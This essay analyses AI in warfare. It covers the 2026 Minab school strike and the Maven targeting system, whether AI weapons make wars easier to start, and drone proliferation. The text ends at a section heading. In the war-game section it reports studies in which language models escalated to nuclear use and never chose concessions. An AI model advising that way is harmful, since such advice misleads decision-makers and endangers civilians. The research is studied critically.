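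By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds, according to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation published that September. Officers may have had longer than 86 seconds to review each target, because armed forces prepare lists of fixed sites before a war and many people work on them at once. But Bloomberg's sources said that with Maven, building and vetting target lists took minutes instead of hours.

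### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how workers separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. They put up a fence, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Satellite images showed the changes, and the school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

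Saturday is a school day in Iran. News that bombs were falling on Tehran arrived at about 9.40, according to the Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). School staff began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that all schools would close. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving with his son for the supermarket.

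Accounts differ on the time and the number of missiles. Amnesty International UK cites the provincial governor, who put the strike at 10.45. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths, quotes an injured teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit the steps at about 11.16. She said the second came less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved children into the prayer room after the first missile, and the second missile then hit that room. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

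Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175. Much of the difference comes from when people counted and whom they included.

| Source | Dead | How the count was made |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Early count, before DNA testing |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | Forensic identification; includes a six-month-old fetus |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | The minimum includes only people identified by name; the maximum allows for higher early reports |

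An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies were at first impossible to identify. Early counts may therefore have included the same person's remains more than once. Airwars names 123 children, all 13 or younger, among its 157 dead. It does not rely on government lists alone, so it looked for independent sources for each name the prosecutor gave. None of the corrections changes the legal analysis much, but a government that wants to cast doubt on the whole event can point to the discrepancies.

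The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that it "correlated" with a US strike. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

### What investigators have found

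In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it with stray missiles meant for the base next door. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission accepted outdated intelligence as the most likely reason US forces targeted the school, but called the failure to identify it "beyond mere negligence".

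The Pentagon has not published its own review. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the November elections. The elections have passed, apparently without a release. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

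Bloomberg's September investigation is the fullest public account of the review, and it relies on officials who took part. They blamed the strike on old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building was no longer military, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and nobody from that staff looked at the Minab site before the strike. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not do so in this case. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is an overstatement, because the officials described AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

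### Software, database, people or rules

The best-supported cause is the wrong entry in the database. Central Command's officers took the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the building as part of the base. If the 2019 correction had reached that data, the school would almost certainly not have been a target. Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on an outdated map.

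Maven's role is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was human error and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts can be true, because software that works correctly will still recommend wrong targets if its database is wrong. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

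Other evidence suggests that the software did issue warnings. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. This seems to contradict Bloomberg's account that Maven raised no flag, but the two reports may concern different programs or different warnings, one about a record's age and the other about the school specifically. If nobody saw a warning, better software might have saved the children, whereas any officers who saw one and carried on had a chance to check the intelligence and chose speed instead.

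The staff cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in the database entry, but they cannot explain the error itself, which was there for roughly a decade. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. The cuts also stopped one Pentagon office from updating the lists of protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, who worked there, but he added that the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date. Even ten people could not have closely examined more than 1,000 targets in a day. They would have had to start with the likeliest problems before the war, and these might have included a building beside a base, with a playground painted on the ground.

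Permissive rules on casualties explain much less about the school strike than they do about Gaza. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, found that the Trump administration had let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of target. Those changes may have led to deaths elsewhere. But if planners thought the school was a naval building, they probably expected few civilian deaths or none, and even a very strict limit would have allowed the strike. A rule against attacking any fixed site whose record nobody has checked in, say, the past year might have stopped it.

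It seems most plausible that an old human error went uncorrected because several checks failed at once, and that Maven made those checks easier to skip. Maven's part is the least certain because the evidence for it comes from officials' accounts of a review that nobody outside the government can read. Some of those officials may also prefer to blame a machine or a budget cut.

### Verification failed before proportionality

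Proportionality was probably not the first duty to fail in Minab. As Just Security's analysis explains, an officer who believes that a building is military and empty expects almost no civilian harm, so almost any military advantage outweighs it. The judgement may have been reasonable for the building described in the file, but that description had been out of date for ten years. Dorsey's worry about commanders who rely on a casualty figure does not fit this case well, since the mistaken identification made the figure wrong.

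A school is a civilian object, so attacking it breaks the rule of distinction on its face. The United States reads that rule as allowing for a reasonable, good-faith mistake. Whether this mistake was reasonable depends on what the planners did to verify the target. Planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, which may be very little when troops are under fire and the target is moving. But this target was a building that had been in the same place for years, and pictures of it were commercially available, so the case against the planners is strong.

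An attacker who learns that a target is civilian must stop, so the time between the first and second missiles matters. If they arrived less than a minute apart, probably nobody had time to see what the first had done. If staff had time to move children into the prayer room, the gap may have been longer, and investigators would need to establish whether anyone was watching.

Lawyers disagree most about whether this was a war crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was, because it considered the United States reckless, but a criminal court would require a higher standard of proof. Just Security's analysis applies the stricter test of the International Criminal Court's statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge. It doubts that relying on a stale database meets that test and suggests that a US court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic.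 The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues, however, that a sufficiently gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of recklessness or intent.

JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* accepts that the strike was unlawful but not that it was a war crime. It also criticises Iran for opening a school beside a working naval base, because the defender has a duty to keep civilians away from military targets. That criticism is fair, but an attacker still has its own duties.

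Software makes it harder to hold any one person responsible. An intelligence analyst may assume that planners will recheck an old entry, planners may assume that Maven will flag it, and a legal adviser may assume that both have happened. Each of them can be careless without being reckless. In this respect, the Minab strike is a stronger argument for laws that specify who must verify each target than for a ban on a type of weapon. A Tomahawk that flies to fixed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, so a treaty limited to weapons that meet that definition would not have covered the strike.

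### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information, such as websites, and review targets more strictly before a strike.

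These are sensible changes, and they give some support to the view that AI can help protect civilians. A program that compared every military entry in the main intelligence database with recent satellite images, which is tedious work for people, could probably have identified the school years earlier. But Maven still cannot correct that database. Somebody has to act on what it flags, and if CNN's sources are right, Central Command already had warnings in February.

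### The missing comparison

None of this shows whether AI-assisted targeting kills more civilians than targeting without it. Finding out would require comparing strikes planned with and without AI, against similar targets, in places with similar numbers of civilians, and under the same rules.

The wars don't provide a good comparison of civilian harm with and without AI. In Gaza, the IDF loosened its casualty limits as it began to rely on Lavender, so either change could explain a higher death toll. In Iran, Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so the same campaign has hardly any strikes without Maven to compare. Earlier American campaigns, such as the one against Islamic State in Mosul and Raqqa, are hard to compare because they involved different enemies, cities and rules.

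No one has a reliable count of the mistakes in Iran either. Cooper told Congress that his staff had looked into 39 reported incidents and linked only the Minab strike to US forces. If that is correct, US forces made one such mistake in roughly 13,000 strikes. But the UN mission also blames the United States for a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people, which the US government denies. Iran shut down the internet on the first day and kept most foreign journalists out, so a missile strike on the wrong house might never have become known.

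Older test results do not fill the gap. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. The software has changed considerably since then. The test also measured object recognition in images, whereas the mistake in Minab was an outdated label on a building that any recent image would have shown to be a school.

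The Pentagon and the IDF already hold records that could support a much better analysis. These should show when each target entered the list, who or what proposed it, how long people spent reviewing it, how many deaths they expected, and what investigators found afterwards. Even without a perfect control group, researchers could use them to test whether strikes went wrong more often when targets were reviewed for minutes rather than hours.

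## Whether AI weapons make it easier to start and widen a fight

The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, not to the decision to go to war. If AI weapons led governments to fight more often, civilians could end up worse off even if every strike became more accurate. Critics of the weapons claim that leaders will start more fights when their own soldiers are safe, that they will strike more often once they are fighting, and that in a crisis, machines that react to each other in seconds will widen the fighting before anyone can stop it. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is quite different, though people often treat them as one.

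### What a leader stands to lose

Suppose a leader compares the expected gain from a fight, which is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of winning, with the expected losses. The numbers here are invented, and the chance of winning is 50% with either troops or drones. Sending troops brings expected losses of 60 units: 40 for the twenty soldiers the army expects to lose, at two units each, and 20 for money, diplomatic damage and the risk of retaliation. Drones put no soldiers in danger, so the expected losses fall to 25 units, made up of the same 20 plus 5 for lost machines.

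| Dispute | Value of winning | Expected gain | Fight with troops (cost 60)? | Fight with drones (cost 25)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smugglers' camp across the border | 30 | 15 | No | No |
| Shelling of border villages | 80 | 40 | No | Yes |
| A contested island | 110 | 55 | No | Yes |
| An ally facing conquest | 200 | 100 | Yes | Yes |

The leader ignores the smugglers and defends the ally with or without drones. Drones change the decision only for disputes worth between 50 and 120 units, which matter to the leader but are not worth twenty soldiers' lives.

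The result depends partly on how likely the drones are to succeed and how many others have them. Drones cannot occupy an island, and if they had only a 30% chance of success, the leader would still fight over the island but no longer over the villages. If the rival could send its own drones against the leader's cities, and this added 35 units to the expected cost, the total would return to 60 and the leader would no longer be tempted to fight.

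In this calculation, deaths in the target country count only for the diplomatic damage they cause, while the deaths of the leader's own soldiers count directly. This is the risk-transfer argument against uncrewed weapons, which holds that they move the danger of war from the people who choose it, and the soldiers they answer for, to the people who live where the weapons land. But making force easier to use is not always worse, because a government that would not risk its troops to stop a massacre abroad might send drones.

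Most of this applies to any drone, with or without AI. A pilot who steers a drone from another continent is already safe, so making the drone autonomous saves no more lives on that side. But AI lets drones work where jamming would have cut their radio link, and it lets one operator run many of them. A government that could once have reached a heavily jammed area only with crewed aircraft may now be able to send drones there.

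### Drones and public support for war

In a democracy, fear of casualties restrains leaders partly because voters punish them for soldiers' deaths. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested whether drones weaken that restraint. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each person one of twelve mock news stories about a planned US attack in Yemen. Depending on the story, the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a foreign state for threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings or protect a government from its internal opponents. About 300 people read each story.

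Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They supported drone attacks more than ground attacks, whatever the purpose, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft, except when the aim was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove" in every version, and using drones instead of ground troops raised it by about as much as men's and women's support differed. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

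Even this small effect may be an overestimate. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) points out that people who read about a drone strike may assume leaders chose drones because the area was too dangerous for troops. Their answers would then partly reflect that assumption. To try to prevent this, participants in the paper's three experiments were told that the weather had determined the choice.

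These surveys measure the opinions of American civilians, but governments decide whether to go to war. A president may not need public support to launch a few strikes that hardly anyone notices, and the surveys cannot detect that. Rulers who do not face elections may care less about casualties to begin with, in which case drones would affect their decisions less. The surveys therefore only weakly support the claim that drones make it easier to start a war. They give little reason to expect autonomy to add much to this effect because, as Walsh and Schulzke noted, more advanced drones cannot make operators who are already far from the battlefield any safer.

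### Losing a drone and losing a crew

A fight also widens when one side retaliates, and losing an uncrewed weapon may provoke less retaliation than losing a crewed one. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

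Two incidents could differ for many reasons, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the same contrast in an experiment. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams and acted as US planners. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a US ally, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people on board had died.

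None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, this split would have occurred by chance one time in 35. In their discussions, players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

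Seven teams is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This fits what happened in 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million and the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

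All of this concerns only how a country reacts when it loses a drone. A country whose people have been killed by a drone is unlikely to care that it had no pilot. The players were also American military personnel, and an elected leader under public pressure might choose differently. Restraint also might not last if a rival shot down drones every week.

### A milder option, or an extra one

Supporters of uncrewed weapons use this evidence to argue that drones give leaders options between doing nothing and launching a bombing campaign. Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A leader who must respond to a provocation can send a drone to watch, or shoot down an opponent's drone, without killing anyone.

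Whether this makes war less likely depends on what the leader would have done otherwise. In the table above, the leader would have sent troops to defend the ally, so using drones there saves soldiers' lives. But the leader would not have fought over the villages or the island without drones. If drones had only a 30% chance of winning, the leader would still send troops to the ally, because the expected gain minus the cost would be 40 units with troops and 35 with drones. Drones would then add a fight over the island without replacing troops in any other fight.

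In a crisis, drones could likewise lead to more retaliation overall, even if each loss is less likely to provoke it. Lin-Greenberg accepts that governments may send drones more often than crewed aircraft, and another of his wargames suggests that rivals are readier to shoot them down. Suppose a country flies 100 crewed patrols a year, loses 1% of them, and retaliates with force after 30% of losses, or 0.3 times a year. If it flies 400 drone patrols instead, loses 4%, and retaliates after only 5% of losses, it has sixteen times as many losses and retaliates 0.8 times a year. In this example, drones would be safer only if the country retaliated after fewer than about 2% of drone losses. Nobody has good figures for real crises, so it is too early to say that cheap drones calm them.

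Recent wars give more support to the claim that leaders with AI strike more often once a war has begun. With Gospel in Gaza and Maven in Iran, the number of strikes was no longer limited by how fast staff could find targets. Nobody knows how many strikes the same leaders would have ordered without the software, since both governments had also decided to fight hard. Still, finding targets faster makes a larger campaign possible, whatever the leaders intended at the start.

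### When machines answer machines

The speed of automated weapons could widen a fight that neither side chose. Suppose two air-defence networks each return fire two seconds after the other side launches. A single false alarm could lead to 30 launches in the first minute, while an officer is still trying to reach headquarters. The commanders would then have to decide whether to call off a battle that had already caused losses, without knowing who started it.

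Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, treat such automated self-defence as one of two ways AI could be involved in starting a war. Their examples are automatic responses to cyberattacks and encounters between uncrewed aircraft or submarines. An automatic cyber counterattack carries the added danger of hitting a bystander, because attackers often work through computers in other countries.

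The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how delaying retaliation can help keep a fight from widening. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy did not strike back at once, but said the United States should attack the missile sites if more planes came under fire. The delay left time for the negotiations that ended the crisis. An automatic rule to destroy any site that fired on an American plane would have removed that time and treated an unauthorised shot as a decision by the Soviet government.

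The evidence that AI weapons make it easier to start and widen a fight is mostly reasoning and past close calls between human forces. The risk also depends on how governments set up the weapons. A weapon can be set to fire once and then wait for orders, or to hold fire until the other side shoots first, as an incidents agreement might require. Governments are least likely to accept such limits for the defences of a base or a warship, because waiting could get the people there killed. The Pentagon's 2023 rules exempt these defences from senior review if a person supervises them, although a supervisor with two seconds to act can do little.

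### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now far out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

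*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much more elaborate game. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

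At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in about one game in six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. The deadline games also used different crisis scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

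The 95% sounds worse than it is, because each game contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent one-in-ten chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, about 96% of games would include at least one crossing. Decisions in a game actually depend on earlier ones, but a model can still avoid nuclear use on most turns and use a nuclear weapon in almost every game.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes how the study handles accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more severe, never a milder one. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne's paper reports this and notes that only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. But at one point the paper also describes GPT as "willing" to go that far, which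 contradicts its own results.

The scoring matters at least as much. Territory went to whichever side escalated further in a turn, which rewarded escalation and discouraged concessions. Unlike real leaders, the models also didn't have to live in the country after the war. It is still worrying that none of them offered even a small concession when losing.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned this from what strategists publish. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. The public texts used to train a model would therefore include the threats but few of the doubts.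 This is plausible, though nobody has shown that it explains the behaviour.

Models were less aggressive in a larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference in results is unlikely to come only from the choice of models. The setup of the test seems to matter a great deal. The benchmark asked single multiple-choice questions with nothing to win, while Payne's models played a long contest against an opponent.

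The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others.

Panda and Reddie conclude that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who fight wars. They are right about governments' own decisions. Payne's results cannot show whether a president facing defeat would use a nuclear weapon, and even a game with human experts, like Lin-Greenberg's, shows only which responses are plausible. But games between models do show what advice a leader might get from such a model, and how far a deadline or different wording could change it.

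### AI advice on going to war

That advice is the more immediate concern. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

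Erskine and Miller describe how AI affects decisions on war. AI already helps to collect and analyse intelligence for leaders, and companies have reportedly tested software that predicts an adversary's attacks. Scale AI, which produced the nuclear benchmark with a Washington think tank, has advertised a version of Meta's Llama model to the military for planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. Erskine and Miller expect leaders to use models more directly for advice on whether to fight. They fear that leaders will mistake fluent text for careful judgement, defer to it, and then blame the machine.

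This argument relies partly on the view that language models cannot reason or judge at all, which many researchers would dispute. But the concern does not depend on that view, because a model with excellent judgement would still sometimes be wrong, and a leader who had stopped questioning it would not notice.

A head of government considering war usually has more time and more advisers than an officer with 20 seconds for each name on a target list, which ought to reduce automation bias. But if the intelligence agency, the defence ministry and the foreign ministry all use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and the leader will hear what sound like three independent warnings.

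Warnings of surprise attack are especially likely to be false, because such attacks are rare. Suppose a rival prepares an attack in one week out of a thousand, and the software never misses it but raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. About ten in eleven alarms will then be false. Leaders who know this can wait for other evidence, but those who have heard only that the software has never missed an attack may strike first.

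Models' recommendations also depend on which country they are advising. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of the difference may reflect real policies, since the models often reasoned from a country's stated doctrine. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might expect a nuclear threat more often than the situation justified, and recommend preparations that North Korea would find threatening.

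AI advice could also prevent wars. Leaders have often started wars because they expected a quick victory, and a model that listed what could go wrong might be more useful than an adviser who was afraid to. The LessWrong post proposes systems that could object to an escalation or veto it but never recommend one. That would remove the risk that a model's advice would lead a leader to start a war. Governments would find a veto much harder to accept than an objection, because a rival that learned how to trigger the veto could prevent a country from defending itself.

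## How the weapons spread and whether supply can be controlled

A leader has less reason to send drones to a contested island if the rival can send its own. The spread of AI weapons may therefore deter some attacks, but it also gives more governments and armed groups a cheap way to attack. The ICRC wants to ban transfers of autonomous weapons that target people, and Dodge and Hochberg want to deny chips to China. Both proposals assume that governments can still control supply.

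### What has to spread

An army can buy a finished drone, but to fight with AI-guided drones for years it needs a steady supply of airframes and chips, software that can follow or recognise targets, data to train that software, and people who know how to use the drones.

The airframe is the easy part of a drone to build. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) traces the Molniya, a Russian strike drone made of foam and plywood, to volunteers working in garages. The state paid for mass production after the drone proved effective in combat. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000.

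The chips are mostly ordinary commercial products. Bondar searched a Ukrainian military database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and found 705 drone components that could support AI, including processors, memory units and sensors. Companies based in the United States made more than half of these components and 57% of the processors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the components. The count doesn't measure how many of the drones ran AI.

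Recognising a vehicle takes much less computing power than running a chatbot. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. Much of the software is free. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $70, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

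Good training data is harder to get. Forces News reports that Ukraine had collected 228 years' worth of drone video by 2024 and that Russia has no comparable storage system. But most of Ukraine's video comes from cheap analogue cameras, and Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that software trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian. An army expecting to fight in a jungle or a large city would also need different footage.

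Skill is probably the scarcest thing an army needs to use these weapons. Russia had factories, engineers and an urgent need, yet its army was unprepared for drone warfare in 2022. Project Archangel, a volunteer network started by a Russian businessman, opened training centres in about 20 cities and taught thousands of people, usually in two or three months. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up its own version, Rubicon, whose pilots both fight and teach. Ukrainian units then reported that Russian attacks were better coordinated. Bondar concludes that battlefield results depend on training as well as hardware.

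AI can replace some of this skill. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study from Bondar's think tank, CSIS, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% and reduced the training pilots needed. But people still have to find the enemy, maintain the drones and change tactics when the enemy does.

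### How many drones can guide themselves

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put FPV production for 2026 at 8–9 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Ukraine's military expected Russia to make more than 7 million that year (Federalna, 2026, *Ukrajina najavila povećanje proizvodnje dronova u odgovoru na rusku agresiju*).

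All these figures come from one side in the war, and outsiders cannot check them. Procurement records are at least consistent with them. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's purchasing agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline. A former Ukrainian defence minister quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) says drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes.

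It is much less clear how many of these drones can complete an attack by themselves. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that less than 0.5% of the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. That figure is badly out of date, but neither army has published a comparable one for 2026. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025. Longer-range drones that attack supply convoys followed in spring 2026. Every mass-produced Russian Molniya now has basic AI guidance, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

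Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are a strong competitor to AI-guided drones. The pilot's commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. These drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20% (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*), so at most 30% of that force's drones need AI to get past jamming. The overall share of drones with AI guidance is probably far above the 2024 level, but it could still be a minority.

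AI guidance is likely to keep spreading because it is cheap compared with the drones it saves. Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) reports The Fourth Law's claim that its module makes a drone four times as likely to hit its target. The company's founder had earlier cited preliminary results from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, so both claims may rest on the same small test.

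Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 20% of the time. Each hit then takes five drones and costs $2,500. If a $70 module raises the hit rate to 80%, the cost per hit falls to about $710. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate to just 23%.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The Molniya has last-mile guidance, but its operator still picks the target, so the ICRC would not class it as an autonomous weapon. The software follows a moving shape and does not identify it as a tank or a tractor.

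Bondar judges that the V2U, the Russian drone described at the start, is probably fully autonomous. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile networks. Those recovered in October and November had a computer able to run image-recognition software but no means of communicating with an operator. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

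The missing modem is good evidence that nobody steers the drone in flight, but it does not by itself show that the drone picks its own targets, since older cruise missiles also fly without an operator. The evidence for target selection comes from recovered software and observed behaviour, which are harder to interpret. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* is more sceptical about full autonomy, and reports that people on both sides worry about drones attacking their own troops.

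That worry may slow the spread of drones like the V2U, but a shortage of soldiers encourages it. An official on Ukraine's security council told Defense One that about ten people might one day approve interceptions for a whole network of defensive drones. In October, Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that Zelensky had warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

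### How states pass the technology on

Russia's exchange with Iran shows how quickly buyers can become suppliers. Iran sold Russia Shahed attack drones and helped it build them. Russian engineers improved the drones' navigation and resistance to jamming, and added image recognition to some. According to reports that Bondar cites, Iran used Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

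China's main role in supplying the chips in Russian drones is as a transit route rather than a manufacturer. After the United States and its allies restricted exports in 2022, their direct sales to Russia fell sharply while shipments from China and Hong Kong grew. India also became a route, and according to reports in 2024 it was the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia. The shipments included servers with Nvidia chips, some sent through drug companies.

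*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a working network for exchanging knowledge. The evidence is much stronger for trade between Russia and Iran than for a four-way exchange of AI. North Korea's clearest gain is the first-hand experience of drone warfare its soldiers got while fighting for Russia. Bondar expects China's help to depend on its own strategic interests, so China may hold back.

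Ukraine is spreading the technology too. It has offered its combat video to Britain and other allies. A German-Ukrainian factory in Germany has begun making more than 5,000 long-range strike drones, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). These transfers help Ukraine survive, and few of its supporters would want to stop them. They also leave more companies and engineers able to build such weapons after the war.

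### Cartels and other armed groups

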